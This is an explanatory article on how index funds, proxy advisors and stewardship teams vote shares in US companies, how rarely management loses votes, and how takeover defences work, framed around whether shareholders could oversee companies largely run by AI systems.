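# Index funds, proxy advisors and AI-assisted voting: can shareholders oversee AI-run companies?

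## Who owns a listed company, and who casts the votes?

A listed company is one whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Each share entitles its holder to a proportional part of any dividend the board declares and of whatever remains if the company winds up and pays its debts. A share usually also carries one vote on the matters that the law and the company's charter reserve to shareholders. Those matters are few because shareholders do not run the business. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and supervises management on their behalf.

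Shareholders vote at an annual meeting, or at a special one when something such as a merger cannot wait. The company itself proposes almost everything on the ballot. In the twelve months to June 2025, shareholders of the 3,000 largest US public companies considered 26,106 proposals, according to the *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026), the yearbook of the Investment Company Institute, the US fund industry's trade association. Management put forward 25,624 of them and shareholders 482. Most are elections in which the board nominates exactly as many candidates as there are seats. (An election in which a dissident shareholder nominates rival candidates is a proxy contest.) These uncontested elections accounted for 73% of the votes that funds cast, management pay for 13% and ratifying the company's auditor for 11%.

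Some shareholder votes bind the company, while others are advisory, meaning the board may legally ignore the result. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, requires listed companies to hold regular advisory "say on pay" votes, in which shareholders approve or reject the pay of top executives. Most shareholder proposals, which ask the board for anything from a climate report to a change in the voting rules, are also advisory. Merger votes are binding and usually require a majority of all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

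Shareholders cast hardly any of these votes in person. Almost all vote by proxy, which means giving someone else the authority to cast their votes as instructed. The company sends out a proxy statement that lists the items and the board's recommendations, and shareholders return their instructions, nearly always electronically. On most items, only the votes cast count, so when a share isn't voted, every share that is voted carries more weight.

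In a company with dual-class shares, some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. Suppose the founder holds 10 million shares with ten votes each and the public holds 90 million with one vote each. The founder then has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 53%, while owning a tenth of the equity. Every pension plan and index fund could vote against the founder and still lose. Alphabet and Meta both have ten-vote shares.

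### From a saver's $10,000 to a ballot

Most people who own part of a large company own it through a fund. An index fund holds shares in every company on a published list instead of picking companies, an approach called passive investing. The best-known list, the S&P 500, contains 500 leading US companies that a committee selects by market value and other published rules. A saver might have $10,000 in the iShares Core S&P 500 ETF, a BlackRock index fund whose units trade on an exchange like shares. The fund divides its money roughly in proportion to the companies' size. Equibles' *S&P 500* (2026), a web page that draws on the fund's holdings file, lists Vertiv, a maker of data-centre equipment, at 0.17% of the fund, so the saver has $17 in Vertiv. At an assumed share price of $170, that is a tenth of a share. If a company made up 5% of the index, the saver would have $500 in it, or two shares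 at $250 each.

The saver cannot vote that tenth of a share because the fund owns it, and the saver owns only a piece of the fund. Someone who buys a company's shares directly through a broker can still direct the vote, although the broker's nominee may appear on the company's register. *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism* (Gilson and Gordon, 2013) describes a fund investor as having an undivided interest in the pool and no way to reclaim the votes attached to any one company's shares. Some managers have since made partial exceptions through pass-through voting, which lets fund investors choose how the shares behind their investment are voted.

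The vote passes down a chain that starts with the end saver, the person whose money is in the fund and who bears the gain or loss. Households held 87% of the assets of US mutual funds at the end of 2025, according to the Investment Company Institute. The saver decides which fund to buy and when to sell it, and pays for most of the rest of the chain through a fee that the fund deducts from its assets.

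Even then, the saver often chooses from a short menu of funds in an employer's retirement plan or follows a financial adviser's recommendation. Plan trustees and advisers charge for this, directly or through the plan, and owe the saver a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the saver's interest.

The fund has its own board of directors or trustees, which hires an asset manager (here BlackRock) to run the portfolio and usually hands over the voting as well. The fund's investors pay for both services. The asset manager earns a percentage of the money it manages. It answers to the fund's board and, if it is a listed company like BlackRock, to its own shareholders. It too has a fiduciary duty, to vote in the best interest of the fund's investors.

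A stewardship team within the asset manager sets voting policy, reviews ballots, decides how to vote and talks to companies. The manager pays the team out of its own revenue, which raises the question of whether index funds have reason to watch the companies they own. Vanguard's *2025 Annual Report Investment Stewardship* records votes on 190,710 proposals at 13,432 companies in one year. Vanguard's team held discussions with 1,336 companies, mostly large ones, which accounted for 66% of the money Vanguard had in shares. The team also said it did not seek to influence the strategic or operational decisions of the companies where it votes.

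Stewardship teams buy voting research and recommendations from proxy advisors, the two largest of which are ISS and Glass Lewis. The advisors answer to their clients, who can ignore the advice. Gramitto Ricci, Greenwood and Sautter (2025), in *The Shareholder Democracy Lie*, object that these firms have great influence over companies in which they hold no direct stake. The manager submits its votes through a voting platform, software that it pays for and often gets from the proxy advisor. The platform doesn't judge the merits of a proposal, but it can apply a preset rule to thousands of items. The votes then pass through banks and brokers to whoever counts them, and an error on the way can lose or miscount a vote.

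The company at the end of the chain pays for its own meeting with its shareholders' money. Its directors answer to those shareholders, which in practice means the stewardship teams that hold the votes.

Abbott Laboratories, a medical company in the S&P 500, put its executive pay to a vote in April 2025. *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (Illian, 2026) reports that BlackRock and Vanguard voted in favour, while two European managers, LGIM and UBS, voted against. LGIM objected that Abbott used a single performance measure for long-term awards, and UBS objected that the awards ran for less than three years. A saver's indirect stake in Abbott therefore counted for or against the package depending on which manager ran their fund, and the saver probably didn't know how the manager had voted.

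### From Berle and Means to agency capitalism

In the classic account of corporate ownership, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described large US companies whose shares were spread among many small holders. None of them owned enough to make watching the managers worthwhile, and acting together was too difficult, so ownership was separated from control. Economists later called the resulting losses agency costs. They arise because an agent wants slightly different things from the person they act for, who cannot watch closely enough to prevent the losses. Scholars have disagreed about which losses matter. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, note that Berle and Means worried above all about managers who enrich themselves through dealings with their own company, and looked to the law for a remedy. Michael Jensen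 and William Meckling, in 1976, stressed the perks that managers buy with company money and put more faith in private devices such as financial incentives.

Gilson and Gordon argued that the picture of scattered owners had become obsolete. Institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds held about 6.1% of US shares in 1950 and 28.4% in 1980. By 2009 they held 50.6%, and 73% at the thousand largest companies. Two things drove the change. Governments moved retirement saving into private, prefunded plans, and finance theory persuaded investors to hold a bit of everything. (The older picture was never quite exact either: Gilson and Gordon cite work by Clifford Holderness that found a holder of 5% or more at 89% of S&P 500 companies.)

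Gilson and Gordon called the new arrangement agency capitalism, in which agents such as fund managers hold and vote shares for the savers who bear the gains and losses. Berle and Means had described one agency problem, that company managers may not do what shareholders want. Agency capitalism adds a second, that the institutions holding the shares may not do what savers want. The second problem can let the first persist. In 2009, 25 institutions held 37% of Apple, few enough to coordinate, so shareholders were no longer too scattered to act. But a fund manager competes on performance relative to rival funds, and improving a company also helps every rival fund that holds its shares. Gilson and Gordon concluded that such a manager would rather sell a disappointing share than try to change the company.

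Gilson and Gordon called modern institutional investors "rationally reticent". Small shareholders in the 1930s were rationally apathetic and did not bother to vote. A modern institution will vote on a proposal somebody else brings, and may vote sensibly, but it will seldom draw one up. They therefore gave a large role to activist hedge funds, which buy a stake, work out a plan for the company and ask the institutions to back it.

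Index funds fit this account imperfectly. They cannot sell a disappointing company while it remains in the index, so voting and private talks with the company are almost their only tools. That could be a reason for them to vote well, or a sign that nobody in the chain has a credible threat left. Gilson and Gordon's argument does not favor either reading.

### How much the largest managers hold

According to the Investment Company Institute, index funds that invest in US companies held 19% of the value of the US stock market at the end of 2025, up from 11% in 2015. The Institute describes this as a relatively small share. Its count leaves out index money held outside registered funds, such as in accounts that managers run for a single pension plan, and does not show how few firms control the total.

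The usual measure of index-fund ownership is the combined holding of the Big Three (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street), the largest managers of index funds. In *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters*, Bebchuk and Hirst (2022) estimated that they held 7.1% of the typical S&P 500 company in 2000 and 21.9% at the end of 2021, including shares in their actively managed funds. Goswami (2025), in *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*, gives roughly 20% of the whole US market in December 2025. Illian gives a lower figure, 15–16% of the S&P 500, but shows no calculation for it. Bebchuk and Hirst's estimate deserves more trust because they built it from regulatory filings.

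The Big Three's share of the votes is larger than their share of the stock, because they nearly always vote and many other shareholders do not. Illian cites research that about 71% of retail shareholders and 9% of institutions do not vote their shares. Bebchuk and Hirst give the Big Three's share of votes cast at S&P 500 meetings as 24.9% in their introduction and 27.5% in their detailed table, and do not explain the difference. A separate 2020 estimate on the Oxford Law Blogs gave them 25.0% of the votes on 20.1% of the shares, so a quarter of the votes is a reasonable working estimate.

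BlackRock officers have disputed how much such figures matter. Barbara Novick, then a vice chairman, pointed out that the three firms managed only about 10% of *global* equity, and that some large clients keep their votes. Bebchuk and Hirst answered that the US market is the one at issue, and that in 2022, after BlackRock had widened its client voting programme, clients directed the votes on only about a tenth of its index equity assets. Novick's argument about the future was stronger. Bebchuk and Hirst had projected from the 2008–2017 trend that the Big Three would cast 40.8% of S&P 500 votes by 2038, but their later table shows the three firms' stake almost flat between 2019 and 2021, at 21.5%, 21.1% and 21.9%.

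It also matters whether the three firms can be treated as one bloc. In *Hidden power of the Big Three*, Fichtner, Heemskerk and Garcia-Bernardo found that the three combined were the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 companies. But they compete for savers and vote separately, so treating them as one shareholder is a strong assumption. Since the start of 2026, Vanguard itself has had two voting teams, one for its broad index funds and another for its US sector and style funds and its quantitative funds. Vanguard's *Illustrative beneficial ownership information* assigns about 129 million Abbott shares to one team and 46 million to the other. *Vanguard's Updated Voting Policies*, a review by the law firm Cooley, found no substantive difference between the two teams' 2026 policies for US companies.

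### When AI does the managing

Berle and Means, and later Gilson and Gordon, assumed that a company's managers were people. An AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make or prepare most operating and strategic decisions while humans keep the formal offices. The law is one reason humans would keep them, since Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, allows only natural persons to be directors. Shareholders would see human names on the ballot, as at any other company, and might not be able to tell from it how much those people decide.

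The risk in that situation is nominal oversight, which exists formally but seldom changes what the overseen party does. A board exercises nominal oversight if it approves every plan an AI system drafts because no director can find fault with it in the time available. So does an asset manager whose votes never change what any company does.

Shareholders could try to discipline an AI-run firm by voting out its directors, rejecting its pay plans, refusing its mergers or selling to a buyer who would replace the board. But the savers who bear the losses do not hold these powers. Small stewardship teams do, with advice from proxy advisors, and some asset managers have begun to use their own AI systems to prepare votes. If the board's control over the company's AI were nominal, the shareholder vote would be one of the few checks left, and it would depend on people who also use software to help decide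 what to approve.

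## How often do shareholder votes defeat management?

Most US annual meetings take place during the proxy season, from January to June, and management wins every item at most of them. In *2026 Proxy Season Review*, Marchis-Mouren and Lapore (2026) counted the 2026 results for the Conference Board, a business research group. They covered the Russell 3000, an index of roughly the 3,000 largest US listed companies. Management lost fewer than one in a hundred votes on executive pay and about one in thirteen on shareholder proposals, which it nearly always opposes.

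The table gives their figures, with two exceptions. The average for pay comes from Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), and the 2025 figure for proposals comes from *2026 Annual Report and Proxy Season* by Perry, Walsh and Zepralka (2025).

| Vote at Russell 3000 companies, January–June | Votes in 2026 | Average support in 2026 | Management defeats in 2025 | Management defeats in 2026 |
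|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director elections | no total given | 95% | 57 nominees below half | 50 nominees below half |
| Say-on-pay | 2,179 | 92% | 25 | 19 |
| Shareholder proposals | 398 | 24% | 55 passed | 30 passed |

### Directors who lose and stay

Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) tracked 8,167 director votes up to late May and found that 18 nominees, about 0.2%, received less than half the votes cast. For the whole season, *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* by Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues (2026), written for the proxy advisor Glass Lewis, counted 28 such nominees in the Russell 3000, while the Conference Board counted 50. Neither team explains the gap. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments* gives a higher rate for 2025, when 473 of 22,797 directors (2%) received less than half the votes in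 a wider set of companies covered by Broadridge, a firm that processes proxy votes.

A nominee with less than half the votes may still win, depending on the company's voting rule. Under plurality voting, the default in Delaware, the candidates with the most votes fill the seats. A single vote is therefore enough to win an uncontested election, and a shareholder who objects can only withhold support. Under majority voting, a nominee needs more votes for than against. Many companies also require a director who falls short to offer to resign.

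Suppose a sitting director gets 40 million votes for and 60 million against or withheld.

1. Under plurality voting, the director has won a new term. Unless the company has a resignation policy, nothing else happens.
2. Under majority voting, the director has failed to win a new term. But Delaware law lets a sitting director serve until a successor takes the seat, so the director remains in office.
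3. If the company has a resignation policy, the director offers to resign. A committee of the board recommends whether to accept, and the other directors decide, typically within about 90 days.
4. If they refuse, the director stays until the seat next comes up for election, and the board can nominate the same person again.

Shareholder advocates call a director who stays on the board without majority support a zombie director. Castro and colleagues counted 63 nominees without a majority in 2026 across all the US companies that Glass Lewis covers, down from 72 in 2025. Only four had left their boards when the count was published in late August. Boards had refused 11 resignations, and the other 48 directors were still in place, some perhaps awaiting a decision. Jay Hoag, the lead independent director of Netflix, is a recent example. Shareholders voted against him in June 2025 after he had missed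 more than a quarter of the previous year's meetings. He offered to resign, and the board kept him.

Majority voting was meant to make directors more accountable to shareholders. *Does Majority Voting Improve Board Accountability?* (2016), by Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch, Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, studied uncontested elections from 2007 to 2013, when many companies adopted the rule. Directors at those companies fell short of a majority even less often than directors under plurality voting, and the few who did were unlikely to have to leave. The paper found partial support for four explanations: the rule may have attracted companies that already listened to shareholders, it may have pushed boards to listen more, companies may have campaigned harder for votes, and shareholders may have held back once a no vote had consequences. Early adopters had been responsive beforehand and changed little,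 while there was some evidence that later adopters became more responsive after the switch. A low defeat rate is therefore hard to interpret, since some boards may avoid defeat by giving way early.

### Pay, mergers and contested elections

A failed say-on-pay vote does not cancel the pay, because the vote is advisory and boards usually hold it after making the awards. At Beyond Meat, a maker of plant-based meat, the chief executive's pay rose from $5.0 million to $29.8 million, and the 2026 plan won 32.1% support, according to Boardroom Alpha. Element Solutions, a chemicals company, won 41.4% support after its chief executive's pay rose from $6.9 million to $26.5 million. Warner Bros. Discovery won 17.6% support in an advisory vote on the pay its executives would receive from its merger with Paramount Skydance.

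Merger votes are binding. The season reviews by the Conference Board and Cooley do not count them, but defeats are unusual enough to make news. In October 2025, shareholders of Core Scientific, a data-centre company, voted down a sale to CoreWeave worth about $9 billion when announced, and the deal ended. Defeats would probably be more common if boards could not see proxy votes coming in before the meeting. A board that is losing can postpone the vote, ask the buyer for a better price or call off the deal.

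Votes on changes to a company's charter are also binding, and management often loses them even though most shareholders usually support it. Cooley counted 47 management proposals in 2026 to remove a supermajority requirement, under which a decision needs approval from, for example, two thirds of all outstanding shares. The proposals averaged 77% support, but only 57% passed, largely because many needed a supermajority themselves. Management proposals to elect every director annually averaged 79% support, and 68% passed. The failed proposals count as management defeats, but they leave in place rules that protect boards.

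Contested elections are the only votes that challengers win a substantial share of the time. Since September 2022 the SEC, the US securities regulator, has required a universal proxy card, which lists both sides' nominees. Before that, shareholders voting by proxy had to return one side's card and generally could not pick individuals from both. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore counted 36 proxy contests in the first half of 2026, down from 46 a year earlier. Only two were at S&P 500 companies, compared with 13 in 2025, and only four sought control of the whole board. Many contests end in a settlement before the votes are counted. Boardroom Alpha (2026) reported on four that had gone to a vote by late May. Activists swept the contests at the payments company WEX and the supermarket chain Ingles, and the incumbents won at Daily Journal and Peoples Financial. Four elections are too few to estimate a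 success rate, and activists choose companies where they expect to do well.

### Shareholder proposals and the SEC's retreat

Shareholder proposals pass mainly when they ask for stronger voting rights. Of the 30 that won a majority in 2026, 27 concerned governance. All eight proposals to put every director up for election each year passed, with average support of 82%. So did both proposals to introduce majority voting in director elections and seven of 14 proposals to remove supermajority requirements. None of the 71 proposals for an independent chair passed, nor did any environmental or social proposal, including those about AI. Perry and colleagues count 55 successes in 2025, 43 of them on governance, while Marchis-Mouren and Lapore count 55 on governance alone. On either count, governance successes fell sharply in 2026.

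The number of proposals is also falling. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that Broadridge counted about 789 submissions in 2026, down from 951 in 2025. Average support rose from 24.3% to 27.9%, probably more because of which proposals disappeared than because shareholders became more supportive. The number of environmental and social proposals put to a vote fell by 47%, and those usually get little support, so removing them raises the average. Among governance proposals, Marchis-Mouren and Lapore found that support fell from 38% to 33%.

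SEC Rule 14a-8, which dates from 1942, lets shareholders put these proposals on the company's ballot. A company can exclude a proposal on grounds listed in the rule, such as that it concerns ordinary business or is not a proper subject for shareholder action under state law. For decades, companies that wanted to exclude a proposal asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action" letter stating whether the staff agreed. Companies did not have to ask, but the letters worked as informal rulings.

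The staff has withdrawn in stages:

- In February 2025 it made the ordinary-business and economic-relevance exclusions easier to use. Perry and colleagues report that companies omitted 179 proposals in that season.
- On 17 November 2025 it said that, except on the state-law ground, it would no longer judge whether an exclusion was justified. A company that declared it had a reasonable basis would receive a letter of no objection.
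- In August 2026 it stopped answering altogether.
- On 16 September 2026 the Commission proposed to abolish the rule and leave the matter to state law and company documents.

Companies could exclude shareholder proposals more easily in 2026, but Marchis-Mouren and Lapore found that exclusion requests fell from about 42% of filings to 26%, and that 64% of proposals reached a vote, up from 60%. They suggest that some companies included a proposal rather than risk a lawsuit, because they could no longer rely on the SEC staff's agreement. Proponents filed six lawsuits over exclusions. Because a larger share of proposals reached a vote, the number of votes fell mostly because shareholders filed fewer proposals, although they may have filed fewer because they expected exclusion.

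SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues mainly that Rule 14a-8 exceeds the power Congress gave the agency. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026), the SEC also argues that shareholder proposals take up management time and seldom win a majority, and that shareholders can now campaign online at their own expense. As You Sow (2026), which files such proposals, objects that abolishing the rule would end 83 years of federal protection for raising concerns about corporate risk. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) predicts a court fight if the rule goes, and notes that if the rule exceeds the SEC's power today, it has presumably done so for decades.

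### Tesla's meeting of November 2025

At Tesla's meeting on 6 November 2025, shareholders voted on a binding approval and several advisory proposals. The largest item was the 2025 CEO Performance Award, which offers Elon Musk 423,743,904 restricted shares in 12 tranches that he earns by meeting milestones. In its letter of 27 October, Tesla (2025) presented the vote as a choice about keeping him as chief executive. Glass Lewis (2025) advised against the award because it judged that the new shares would dilute other shareholders' stakes too much. The award passed with 77% of the votes, according to PRI's *Tesla Proposal for Approval of the 2025 CEO Performance Award*. Musk could vote his own stake of about 15% because Tesla had moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas.

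Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk’s CEO role* (2026) reports that Musk had not earned any of the 12 tranches of his conditional award as of Tesla's 2026 proxy statement. Until he earns the shares, the company's secretary votes them in the same proportions as Tesla's other shareholders vote theirs. This arrangement, called mirror voting, keeps the unearned shares from changing the result.

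A shareholder had also proposed that the board authorize an investment in xAI, Musk's private AI company. Musk had suggested a $5 billion investment in July 2024, and Fortune (2025) quotes his post that "Board approval & shareholder vote are needed". The board took no position on the proposal, and Glass Lewis opposed it, arguing that shareholders should not decide such a matter. The proposal received 1.06 billion votes for and 916.3 million against, with more than 473 million abstentions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025). Excluding abstentions, support was 54%. Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, which lowered support to 43%, so the company reported that shareholders had not approved the proposal.

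On 16 January 2026 Tesla agreed to put about $2 billion into xAI's preferred stock anyway. Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026) quotes Tesla as saying it invested on the same market terms as other investors, and notes that shareholders were already suing Musk over founding xAI. The Deep Dive's *Tesla Doubles Down On xAI With $2B Investment* reports that the two companies also signed a framework agreement for assessing joint AI projects. The board did not quite defy its shareholders, since more of them had voted for the investment than against it. But it did not need their approval to invest and did not ask again after failing to get it.

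At the same meeting, a shareholder proposal to elect every director annually won 54% of the votes cast, 1,328,135,664 to 1,118,920,427. Tesla elects only about a third of its board each year. According to UA.News' *Tesla shareholders vote on re-election of chair Denholm* (2026), the proxy advisor ISS said the board should have followed up in 2026 with a binding proposal. The board did not offer one. Tesla replied that the change needs the support of two thirds of all outstanding shares, not just a majority of those voted. ISS recommended voting against the chair, Robyn Denholm, because of the board's response to that vote, and Glass Lewis also recommended voting against her. Shareholders re-elected her on 3 December 2026 for a term ending in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

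### Who wins the close votes

In *Management Always Wins the Close Ones* (2008), Yale law professor Yair Listokin found that management was overwhelmingly more likely to win votes on its own proposals narrowly than to lose them narrowly. The two should be about equally common if neither side can steer the result near the passing line. He inferred that management learns the likely result before the meeting and acts on it. Laurent Bach and Daniel Metzger found a similar pattern for shareholder proposals between 2003 and 2016 in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (2019), with the number of results dropping sharply just past 50% support.

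Neither study shows that managers cheat. A company sees proxies come in, and if the count is close it can call large shareholders, make concessions or adjourn the meeting to gather more votes. Its opponents often don't have this running count. The effect is limited to close votes, so it cannot explain why the average director gets 95% of the vote.

Companies have recently found another source of votes in their individual shareholders. In 2025 Exxon Mobil introduced a programme that lets these shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting, which they can override. Perry and colleagues report that individuals own about 40% of Exxon's shares and typically vote only a quarter of them. That leaves some 30% of Exxon's shares unvoted, and any whose owners enroll will by default be voted with management. Tesla has announced a similar programme for meetings after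 December 2026.

### Do lost votes still change anything?

The best evidence on directors comes from Reena Aggarwal, Sandeep Dahiya and Nagpurnanand Prabhala in *The Power of Shareholder Votes* (2019). In uncontested elections, directors who faced high dissent were more likely to leave the board afterwards. Those who stayed tended to move to less prominent positions and had fewer opportunities on other boards. This is compatible with the Glass Lewis count of four departures out of 63, because that count was made in August and misses directors who leave a year later. The votes may not have caused these outcomes, though, because companies in trouble both draw protest votes and replace directors. Statistical controls only partly separate the effect of the votes from the effect of the trouble.

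Evidence that shareholder votes affect executive pay is weaker in the United States than in Britain. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* reports that companies with adverse say-on-pay votes organized many meetings with shareholders, and that nearly all of them then recorded support above 80%. This suggests that boards take these votes seriously, but it does not show that they cut anyone's pay, since a large one-off award drops out of the next year's figures by itself. In Britain, Fabrizio Ferri and David Maber's *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation* (2013) found that companies responded to high dissent by removing the terms shareholders had criticized, such as generous severance, and that pay became more sensitive to poor performance.

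Losing a pay vote may also expose a company to activists. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) found that about 12% of companies that lost say-on-pay votes in 2025 then drew an activist, compared with about 5% of companies in general. If that 12% refers to the 25 Russell 3000 companies that lost, it amounts to three companies. Poor performance could explain both the lost vote and the activist's interest.

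*The Vote Is Cast* (2012), by Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe, compared shareholder governance proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed to estimate their causal effect. It estimated that adopting a proposal raised the company's value by 2.8%. The comparison is valid only if chance decides which side of 50% a close vote lands on. Bach and Metzger's result undermines that assumption, because companies that manage to defeat a close proposal may differ from those that do not, so the estimate is suggestive at best.

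Withdrawn proposals are the last sign of influence, and the hardest to measure. Shareholders often withdraw a proposal because the company has agreed to part of it, so some successes never reach the ballot. In 2026 proponents withdrew 71 proposals, or 11% of filings, down from 17% in 2025 and 21% in 2024. These totals do not show what the companies conceded, and some proponents may simply have given up. The SEC sees high withdrawal rates as a sign that proponents use the shareholder proposal rule to bargain, and treats that as a reason to abolish it. Without the rule, small shareholders would lose their guaranteed place on the ballot, which they can now give up in exchange for concessions.

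## Can takeovers discipline a badly run company?

Shareholders rarely vote managers out, but a buyer who acquires the company can dismiss them. The legal scholar Henry Manne built a theory on this in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965). When managers run a company badly, disappointed shareholders sell, and the share price falls below what the company would be worth under better managers. A buyer can then offer more than the market price, take control, replace the managers and profit from the increase in value. FEE, a free-market educational foundation, describes the theory as an answer to Berle and Means. In Manne's theory, scattered shareholders only need to accept a good offer, not watch managers or organize a vote.

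According to the law professor Skeel, a takeover can improve the company that changes hands, and the prospect of one can keep managers at other companies from running them badly. The second benefit could be much larger, since it extends to companies that nobody ever bids for.

### What a bid has to earn

Suppose a company has 100 million shares trading at $50, so the market values it at $5 billion. A buyer believes better managers would make it worth $8 billion, or $80 a share.

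1. Shareholders will not sell control at the market price, so the buyer has to add a premium. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *M&A at a Glance* (2026) puts the average for US public companies at 41.6% in the year to July 2026. At 40%, the buyer offers $70 a share, or $7 billion.
2. Bankers, lawyers and lenders charge, say, $200 million, which brings the total to $7.2 billion.
3. If the company does become worth $8 billion, the buyer makes $800 million and the old shareholders have made $2 billion.

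The buyer breaks even only if the company's value rises by 44%, from $5 billion to $7.2 billion. If good managers could make it worth $7 billion, the buyer would lose $200 million, so the present managers could go on wasting $2 billion without the threat of a takeover.

A lower premium would help the buyer, but shareholders who expect the new managers to succeed would rather keep their shares and wait for $80. A buyer who can also save money by merging the company with its own business can afford to pay more. This is one reason well-run companies also get takeover bids, so a bid does not prove bad management.

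### How a board can stop a bid

A hostile bid is one that the target's board opposes. A merger needs the board's approval, so a hostile bidder usually makes a tender offer, which is an offer to buy shares directly from shareholders. Boards have several defences against hostile bids.

A poison pill gives every shareholder except the bidder a right to buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake reaches a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 15%, and the bidder in the example buys 15 million shares at $50. The other shareholders can then buy one new share at $25 for each of the 85 million they own. If they all do, the company has 185 million shares, and the bidder's stake drops from 15% to 8%. Including the money paid for the new shares, each share is worth about $38.50, so the bidder has lost about $170 million. Bidders therefore stop short of the threshold and try to get the pill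 cancelled, which only the board can do.

Few companies have a poison pill in force, but a board can adopt one in a day, using documents its lawyers drafted in advance. Following earlier legal scholars, Baker (2025) calls this possibility a "shadow pill" in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*. Delaware companies have had a shadow pill since the state's Supreme Court upheld the pill in 1985.

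On a staggered board, directors serve three-year terms and only about a third of the seats come up each year. With a pill but no staggered board, a company can hold out until the bidder wins one election. The two together take much longer to beat:

1. In June, just after the annual meeting, the bidder offers $70 a share. The nine directors refuse and adopt a pill.
2. The following May, the bidder wins all three seats on the ballot. Six directors still oppose the offer, so the pill stays.
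3. In May of the year after, the bidder wins three more seats, and its six nominees can cancel the pill.

The bidder has had to win two elections and keep its financing in place for 23 months. Even then, its nominees owe their duties to all shareholders and may decide that $70 is too little.

State law adds further obstacles. Under Section 203 of Delaware's corporation statute, anyone who acquires 15% of a company without the board's approval cannot merge with it for three years. Some other states take away a large buyer's votes until the remaining shareholders restore them. Baker counts at least 157 antitakeover laws passed in 43 states since 1982.

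Dual-class shares can make a bid pointless. If a founder has 53% of the votes with a tenth of the equity, a bidder could buy every public share and still be outvoted.

The table shows the share of companies with each defence at the end of 2025, according to WilmerHale's *2026 M&A Report* (2026). The last column covers companies that raised at least $50 million when they went public in recent years.

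| Defence | S&P 500 | Russell 3000 | Newly public companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison pill in force | under 2% | under 2% | none |
| Staggered board | 10% | 36% | 88% |
| Section 203 (Delaware companies only) | 88% | 79% | 67% |
| More than one class of shares | 8% | 9% | 23% |

Investors have pressed large companies to give up staggered boards, so it is now mainly smaller and younger companies that have the strongest combination of takeover defences.

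### How often hostile bids happen and succeed

Hostile and unsolicited offers made up 14.1% of bids for US public companies worth at least $100 million in 2025, down from 17.6% in 2024, according to Paul, Weiss. *Current Developments in Takeover Law and Practice* (Kirman, Goldfeld and Tetelbaum, 2026) puts such offers at 7.5% of all mergers and acquisitions worldwide. Neither figure shows how many boards resisted, and some unsolicited offers quickly turn friendly.

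*Do Takeover Laws Matter?* (Cain, McKeon and Davidoff Solomon, 2014) counts only completed takeovers that the target had at first resisted. These made up 40% of takeovers in 1967, the year before Congress regulated tender offers, and have averaged below 5% since the late 1980s. A company's chance of such a takeover in a given year peaked at 0.52% in 1973 and never rose above about 0.10% between 1995 and 2013. A chief executive who stayed for ten years in that later period would have faced a risk of at most about 1%. These figures understate the threat somewhat, because a board that expects to lose a takeover fight may agree to a friendly sale.

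TheWrap's *Paramount's Warner Bros. Discovery Pursuit Follows Shaky History for Hostile Bids* cites estimates that 20% to 40% of hostile bids have succeeded over the past two decades. Paramount Skydance's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery succeeded. Its approaches led Warner's board to look for buyers, and the board agreed to sell the studios and streaming business to Netflix for $82.7 billion. Paramount then made Warner's shareholders a tender offer of $30 a share, 140% above the share price before news of its interest leaked. It also sued and started a proxy contest. Warner had no poison pill in force. Its board accepted when Paramount raised the offer to $31, and shareholders approved the deal in April 2026, according to White & Case (2026). Two bidders wanted Warner's film and streaming assets, so the high price is weak evidence of bad management.

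British boards have fewer defences, but hostile bids for UK companies have had little success lately. White & Case's *The year of the bear hug* examined eleven publicly announced approaches to UK companies between January and July 2026. Three turned hostile, and none of those had yet led to a completed takeover.

### Does the threat make companies better?

Most tests compare companies before and after their states passed anti-takeover laws, because these laws changed the threat of takeover without companies choosing their own level of protection. In the best-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003) found that protected managers raised wages and closed fewer old plants, while productivity and profits fell. They called this the "quiet life". Cain and colleagues (2017) examined 17 takeover laws and found that companies with more legal protection had lower market values.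 They also found that protected companies received higher premiums when a bid did come, which is the usual argument for letting boards resist bids.

Baker doubts much of this research. States passed their laws in different years, which can make the standard statistical method give misleading results. When he reanalyzed the data with newer methods, he found little evidence that the laws had any consistent effect. He argues that they added little because boards could already use a pill. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry (2018) had argued that adopting a pill has drawbacks for directors, so the laws still provided some protection. If Baker is right, these laws are a poor way to test whether the threat of a takeover disciplines managers. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?* reviews the research on mergers and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that the market for corporate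 control "produces no meaningful benefits at all".

Some also argue that the threat of a takeover does harm. A project that takes ten years to pay off lowers profits in the meantime. If investors undervalue it, the share price falls, and a bidder can buy the company cheaply and cancel the project. Supporters of staggered boards say these boards protect long-term planning.

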